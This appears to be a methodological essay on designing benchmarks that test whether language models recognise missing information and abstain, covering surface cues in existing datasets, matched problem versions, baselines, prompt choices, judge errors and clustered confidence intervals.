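*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives models a paragraph of premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In one problem, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that each of these implies that fertilizers contain phosphorus. The statement "Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is therefore true. The correct answer is "uncertain" when the premises contain insufficient information to prove or disprove the statement.

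The program that generated all 7,000 problems left two cues to the answer. In true and false problems, the statement was the argument's conclusion or its opposite, so its content always appeared in the paragraph. In uncertain problems, the statement was another sentence on the same topic, which usually shared few words with the paragraph. The longest run of shared words averaged about 10 words in true and false problems and 2.5 in uncertain ones.

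The other cue was in the statement itself. At least 94 per cent of true and false statements came inside a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", compared with 38 per cent of uncertain ones. A rule that checked only for such phrases and ignored the paragraph separated uncertain problems from the rest with 84.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing "not uncertain".

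Chen and colleagues found both cues themselves. They combined the word-overlap rule with a search for negative phrases, and the combined rule chose the correct label out of three 71.8 per cent of the time. It did better than six of the ten models they tested, including GPT-4o, which scored 65.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then rescored the models on only the problems that the rule got wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8 to 83.2 per cent and Llama3-70B from 64.6 to 49.1. They conclude that the cue had substantially inflated the weaker models' scores. But the correct answer to most of these problems is "true" or "false", and every model scored lower on such problems than on those where it is "uncertain". Llama3-70B answered "uncertain" on 56 per cent of problems and scored only 47.6 per cent on all the true and false problems together, so its drop may just come from giving that answer too often.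 The rescoring therefore can't establish that the models used the cue, though it was available to them.

### Absent evidence and insufficient evidence

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models on such cues to see what they would learn. Their task was fact verification, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Dataset makers can produce the "not enough" cases in several ways. For the claim that Mia's notebooks cost $12, they could supply an empty placeholder, a passage about bees, or a sentence saying that Mia bought four notebooks. Only the last requires a model to work out what the evidence proves.

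The researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, on one kind of "not enough" example at a time. After training on placeholders, its F1 was perfect on other placeholders but zero on related passages that didn't settle the claim. The table shows how many of 54 related but insufficient examples, all checked by people, the model recognised after each kind of training.

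| "Not enough" examples used in training | Recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| Empty placeholder | 0 |
| Unrelated passage | 21.6 |
| Sentence from a cited source that doesn't settle the claim | 67.9 |
| Passage that shares many words with the claim | 69.1 |

In most of the errors, the model wrongly judged a claim to be supported. Before any fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled related but insufficient passages well, but after fine-tuning on placeholders alone, it failed on them in every run. A badly built dataset can therefore damage an ability a model already has, as well as make it appear to have one it lacks.

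The placeholders were a deliberately extreme case, but a 2026 competition for systems that answer questions from supplied passages had almost the same flaw. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) report in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Their winning system replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, and got a perfect score on the unanswerable questions.

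Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding irrelevant passages to such questions. They also argue that the shortcut doesn't explain their win, because their system beat the best single model on answerable questions too. But it led by only 0.785 to 0.782 on those, compared with 0.783 to 0.748 overall, so most of its advantage over that model probably came from the other questions.

### Problems with all their context removed

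The three datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues made for *AbstentionBench* have a similar weakness, because they keep only the final question of each problem. One published example, from GSM8K, is "How many bolts in total does it take?" In the full problem, "it" is a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, but in the shortened version "it" refers to nothing. A science example is "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" A third example reads more naturally. It is a question about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, with neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot given.

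The problem about bolts has 22 words in full and 8 after the cut. Every complete problem is longer than its shortened version because the datasets include only problems with some text before the final question. A program could therefore tell complete problems from shortened ones almost perfectly by checking whether anything comes before the question.

The shortened GSM8K problems seem much easier to recognise as insufficient because their gap is obvious. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91 per cent of them, but recognised only 21 per cent of the gaps in Ouyang's two-step problems, which lack a single link in a chain of prices. The tests differ in other ways, but Ouyang's prompt included an instruction to point out missing information and the standard *AbstentionBench* prompt did not, which should have helped the model on Ouyang's problems.

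A model can still fail when the cue is obvious. For example, the reasoning model s1.1 treated the bolts as part of the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

### Write matched versions of each problem

*AbstentionBench* includes a complete version of each shortened problem. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that many older sets of unanswerable questions do not. It creates each of its own unanswerable puzzles by deleting one example from a solvable puzzle. This keeps the topic and wording almost the same, but the unanswerable puzzle always has one fewer example, so a model could still do well by counting examples.

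Mia's problem shows how to remove that cue. The question is always how much change she gets.

| Version | Facts | Numbers | Dollar amounts | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A notebook costs $3. Mia buys 4. She pays with $20. | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| B | Mia buys 4 notebooks. She pays with $20. | 2 | 1 | No |
| C | The notebooks cost $12 in total. Mia pays with $20. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| D | Mia buys 4 notebooks. She pays with $20. The shop is 2 km away. | 3 | 1 | No |

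Most tests use only a pair like A and B. The rule "answer if there are three numbers" scores 100 per cent on that pair. But it wrongly abstains on C and wrongly answers D, so it scores 50 per cent across all four versions, the same as guessing.

But these four versions have another cue. Both solvable problems contain two dollar amounts, and both insufficient ones contain one. The rule "answer if there are two dollar amounts" therefore scores 100 per cent. Four more versions remove this cue:

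| Version | Facts | Numbers | Dollar amounts | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Mia buys 4 notebooks. A pen costs $3. She pays with $20. | 3 | 2 | No |
| F | Mia pays with $20. The notebooks cost 60 per cent of that. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| G | Mia pays with $20. The notebooks cost 60 per cent of that. The shop is 2 km away. | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| H | Mia buys some notebooks. A pen costs $3. She pays with $20. | 2 | 2 | No |

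Each combination of the two counts now occurs once in a solvable problem and once in an insufficient one, so any rule that uses only these counts scores 50 per cent. Other cues remain, since a percentage appears only in solvable versions and a pen only in insufficient ones. A tester can't remove every such cue from one story but can reverse them in others, such as one where the customer buys the pen and the percentage is irrelevant.

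The tester should vary length in the same way, with both long and short versions of each kind. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, checked that length didn't reveal which questions were unanswerable. They wrote 800 pairs of maths questions, each pair about the same operation, with one question that has an answer and one that doesn't, such as 84 ÷ 0. They calculated how often a randomly chosen unanswerable question would be longer than a randomly chosen answerable one, counting ties as half. The result was 49.8 per cent overall and between 47 and 53 per cent in each of 16 categories, where 50 means that length doesn't help to tell the two kinds apart. The same check works for questions with missing facts, although the unanswerable questions in this study break a rule of mathematics instead.

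Writing eight versions takes more work than writing two, and testing a model on all eight costs four times as much. A tester with a small budget could start with A to D and add versions only for the cues that turn out to matter.

### Prove which versions are solvable

A constraint solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations. To check a problem, the tester writes its equations twice, with separate variables, and asks the solver whether both copies can hold with different answers. For version B, with *p* and *q* as the price of a notebook in the two copies, the solver looks for a case where

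20 − 4*p* ≠ 20 − 4*q*

For example, the prices *p* = 2 and *q* = 3 give $12 and $8 in change, so the problem is insufficient. In version A, both prices must be $3, so the answers can't differ. The tester must also check that at least one solution exists, because contradictory facts would leave no pair of different answers either.

Whether a problem gives enough information depends on what the solver may assume. If all prices are whole dollars and Mia buys 11 notebooks with $20, each notebook must cost $1 and she gets $9 back, even though the problem never states a price. Without the whole-dollar assumption, the problem doesn't give enough information to work out her change. The tester should decide which assumptions to allow first and use them for every version of the problem.

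A solver also can't check whether the equations match the English text, so a person has to compare them. Even labels from a program need checking. Chen and colleagues checked the logic of all their problems with an independent program, whose results differed from 28 of the 7,000 labels. Du and Hu found 16 mislabelled questions about limits in earlier versions of their data.

This method works only for problems that someone can translate into equations or formal logic. In law or medicine, the tester has to rely on experts.

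### Check the distractors with people

A distractor may accidentally give the answer or change what the question means. Qiu, Han and Huang had two people review 250 passages meant to be related to a claim but insufficient to settle it. The reviewers rejected 10.8 per cent because the passage settled the claim, was ambiguous or was otherwise invalid.

Reviewers of maths problems should decide, without seeing any model's answers, whether a reasonable reader could use the distractor. Deleting every disputed problem could make the test too easy, as may have happened in the GSM-NoOp audit. It is safer to keep them in a separate group and report results with and without them.

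Distractors can also be too easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues give the example of a problem about cats that also states the humidity. If sentences about humidity never matter, a model can learn to skip them. Yang and colleagues had a language model write distractors that fit the story. Their checklist requires a distractor to have a numerical link to something already in the story, and it rules out ambiguous pronouns, words of contrast such as "but", and remarks that reveal the irrelevance, such as "but he doesn't buy any".

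The test also needs essential facts that look like distractors. Distractors alone, even well-disguised ones, don't show whether a model ignores too much information, as the models trained to resist hints did.

One of Yang and colleagues' problems is easy to adapt so that it doesn't reward surface cues. Tina earns $18 an hour, and one and a half times as much for each hour beyond 8 in a shift. She loses $2 for transport on any shift shorter than 4 hours. If she works 10 hours a day for 5 days, she earns $990 and the transport rule is irrelevant. If she works 3 hours a day instead, she earns $260. The transport rule is now essential and the overtime rule is irrelevant, although the wording of both rules is unchanged.

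### Replace facts and hold out kinds of change

A test that only deletes facts can miss an important weakness. In Madiraju's experiments, models were 8 to 30 points less likely to flag a gap when an invented fact could fill it. Version E of Mia's problem tests for a milder form of this weakness by replacing the price of a notebook with the price of a pen, so a careless solver can still multiply 4 by $3 and answer $8.

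Replacement has a cost too, because a model that uses a fact supplied in the question may only be doing what the user asked.

If a model has trained on problems that lack necessary information, the test should include kinds of changes that were absent from its training. DeBERTa's perfect score on placeholders would have looked like success if the researchers had tested it on nothing else. A developer could, for example, train a model on deleted numbers and vague relationships, then test it on replaced facts and narrowed conditions. Reserving some kinds of changes for the test makes the training set less varied, so the model may learn less.

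All versions of a problem should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Qiu, Han and Huang gave every claim a group number for this purpose. If version A were in the training data and version B in the test data, the model could remember that Mia's notebooks cost $3.

### Run baselines that see only part of a problem

A partial-input baseline is a program that is given too little of a problem to judge it properly. If it still does better than chance, the test contains a surface cue.

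A baseline trained on labelled examples can find surface cues that an untrained one misses. Chen and colleagues first gave GPT-4 their statements without the paragraphs. It scored 33.7 per cent, almost exactly chance, so the statements seemed to contain no cue. But a simple word-counting classifier trained on the same statements scored 63.2 per cent. GPT-4 could use only its knowledge of the world, whereas the classifier could learn the test's patterns from thousands of labelled examples.

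For a set of maths problems, useful baselines include one that is given only the question and one that is given only the number of words, sentences and numerals. A third can count how many words the question shares with the facts. The tester should train each baseline on some of the stories and test it on others. If half the problems are solvable and half lack necessary information, each baseline should score close to 50 per cent.

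A baseline that sees only the facts can score well through sound reasoning if every question is about change, because the facts alone then determine whether the problem is solvable. The tester can prevent this by asking two questions about the same facts. Version A has enough information to calculate Mia's change but not to work out how far away the shop is, and the reverse is true of version D. Neither the facts nor the question alone then reveals the right response. Du and Hu used a similar design for reading comprehension, with 800 pairs of questions, each containing one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same passage.

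When a baseline beats chance, the best response is to rewrite the problems. Reporting scores only on the problems the baseline gets wrong takes less work, but those problems may differ in other ways, as they did in *JustLogic*.

### What to tell the model about abstaining

The prompt can change the result as much as the problems do. When Qiu and colleagues warned models that information might be missing, Qwen3-0.6B's detection rate on altered GSM8K problems rose from 24.2 to 79.2 per cent. The main options measure different things:

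| Instruction | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | What the model does without a warning | A low score could reflect either missed gaps or a habit of answering |
| Say what is missing if the problem can't be solved | Whether the model can find gaps when it has permission to report them | The warning makes the model look for gaps, as users seldom do |
| Label each problem "solvable" or "insufficient" | Whether the model can sort problems | The score may not predict how the model replies to ordinary requests |
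| State the reward for abstaining | Whether the model weighs the risk of a wrong answer | The model may also abstain because a solvable problem is hard |

A tester can run every version of a problem twice, first with no instruction and then with a sentence such as "If the problem does not give enough information, say what is missing." The difference shows how much of the failure disappears when the model is told it may abstain. This requires twice as many responses. The instruction's wording must be the same for solvable and insufficient problems, or it becomes a cue itself.

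Adding only one instruction at a time also helps. To encourage abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt that instructs the model to reply "I don't know" in some cases and to ask for clarification in others. It also contains instructions about images, stereotypes and events up to December 2023. The prompt raised abstention, but nobody can tell which of these instructions was responsible.

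*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model whose prompt states the reward for abstaining, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, a reward of 0.8 means the model should answer only when it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. The stated reward therefore makes clear how cautious the model should be. But a model could then reasonably abstain on a solvable problem that it finds too hard, and the same paper criticises *AbstentionBench* for not separating such problems from unanswerable ones. Matched sets with easy arithmetic, such as Mia's, largely avoid this ambiguity.

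If the test includes invented facts, the prompt should also state what counts as given, for example "Use only the facts in the passage." Madiraju recommends directly scoring whether the model follows this rule, instead of inferring it from problems with deleted facts. The score then applies to tasks with that rule, not to conversations where a user may ask the model to suppose something.

### Score whole sets as well as single responses

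A model should get full credit for a set only if it responds correctly to every version. The three-number rule and a model that always abstains each get half of Mia's eight versions right, but neither gets all eight. Randomly guessing whether to answer or abstain would get every version right about 6 per cent of the time for a set of four and about 0.4 per cent for a set of eight.

This score is harsh on good models too. A model with a 95 per cent chance of handling each version correctly, independent of the others, would get every version right in 81 per cent of sets of four and 66 per cent of sets of eight. A single arithmetic slip also fails the whole set. The tester should therefore also report the average for single responses, and count wrong calculations separately from wrong decisions about whether to answer.

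Reports should always give recall alongside the false abstention rate. For a model that abstains at random, the two rates are equal on average, however often it abstains. The three-number rule abstains on B and H but not on D or E, so its recall is 50 per cent. It also abstains on C and F but not on A or G, so its false abstention rate is 50 per cent. The difference is zero, which correctly shows that the rule can't tell the two kinds of problem apart.

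A test needs one score for detection and another for the model's reason for abstaining. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured how often models abstained and, separately, how often they gave the correct reason. The table shows how this scoring would work for version B, which gives neither the price of a notebook nor the total.

| Response to version B | Gap correctly detected? | Abstained? |
|---|---|---|
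| Asks what a notebook costs | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the change as $20 minus four times the price | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the distance to the shop is missing | No | Yes |
| Notes in its reasoning that no price is given, then answers $8 | Yes | No |
| Answers $8 without comment | No | No |

A judge that looks for doubts in a long chain of thought will sometimes find one where the problem has no gap. The tester can measure how often this happens by running the judge on the solvable versions (A, C, F and G) and comparing the result with the detection rate on the other four.

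A clarifying question should get credit if the answer to it would make the problem solvable. A solver can check this by treating the requested fact as known. In version B, asking for the price or the total would earn credit, but asking for the distance to the shop would not. The tester can then supply the fact and see whether the model solves the problem. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B, when given a warning in the prompt, noticed 81.5 per cent of the gaps but solved only 54.9 per cent of the problems by the end of the conversation. The final solve rate is closer to what users need than a detection score, but measuring it requires a second round of responses and a rule for answering unexpected questions. Needless questions about solvable problems should count as false abstentions.

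### Measure the judge's errors

The judge for *AbstentionBench*, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with people on 88 per cent of 150 responses in a final check. Kirichenko and colleagues had labelled 300 responses but used the other half to develop the judge. The true rate of agreement could be from about 82 to 92 per cent. The responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on general questions, so the check didn't cover mathematics or reasoning models.

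The judge recognised 83 per cent of the abstentions. Its other published scores imply that it also mistook about 9 per cent of ordinary answers for abstentions. If those rates held everywhere, a model that really abstained 10 per cent of the time would appear to do so 16 per cent of the time, and one that really abstained 90 per cent of the time would appear to do so 76 per cent of the time. Such errors make models look more alike than they are. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them with

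true rate = (measured rate − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09)

The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every kind of problem, and for the *AbstentionBench* judge they may not be. Its prompt includes the benchmark's label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on the label would grade the same vague response differently on solvable and insufficient problems. Leaving the label out would prevent this and take no extra work. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a study of how training changes abstention, still used this prompt in November 2026.

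A scoring program can have the same problem. Madiraju read 40 responses by hand and found that a rule for finding definite answers was faulty. Rescoring showed that the rule had missed 21.3 per cent of responses when the invented fact was usable and 4.0 per cent when it was useless, which had made the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it was. People should therefore check a sample of both abstentions and answers from every version.

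Asking the model to end its answer with a fixed phrase, such as "MISSING" followed by the missing fact, would make most of the judging unnecessary. But the prompt would then reveal that facts may be missing, so this method can't replace a judge in the condition without a warning.

### Count problems, not responses

A model that misunderstands how change works will probably get several versions of Mia's problem wrong. Treating its eight responses as independent evidence therefore makes the results look more certain than they are.

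A standard formula gives the size of the error. If each base problem has *m* versions and the correlation between results within a set is ρ, the uncertainty is the same as for a test with

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent responses, where *n* is the actual number. Suppose a test has 200 base problems with eight versions each, and ρ is 0.3. Its 1,600 responses are then worth only about 516 independent ones. For a model that scores 80 per cent, the margin of error is 3.5 points and not 2.

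A tester can get the right margin without knowing ρ by using a clustered bootstrap. A program draws base problems at random, with replacement, keeping all the versions of each one together, and recalculates the score. It repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and the tester reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores. To compare two models, the program should calculate the difference between their scores in each draw, since both answered the same problems.

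By the same formula, using more versions of each base problem makes the average less precise when the total number of responses is fixed. With the same 1,600 responses and the same correlation, 400 base problems with four versions each would be worth about 842 independent responses. Eight versions remove more cues, but if the baselines detect no cue in the four-version sets, the tester should use the remaining responses for new base problems.
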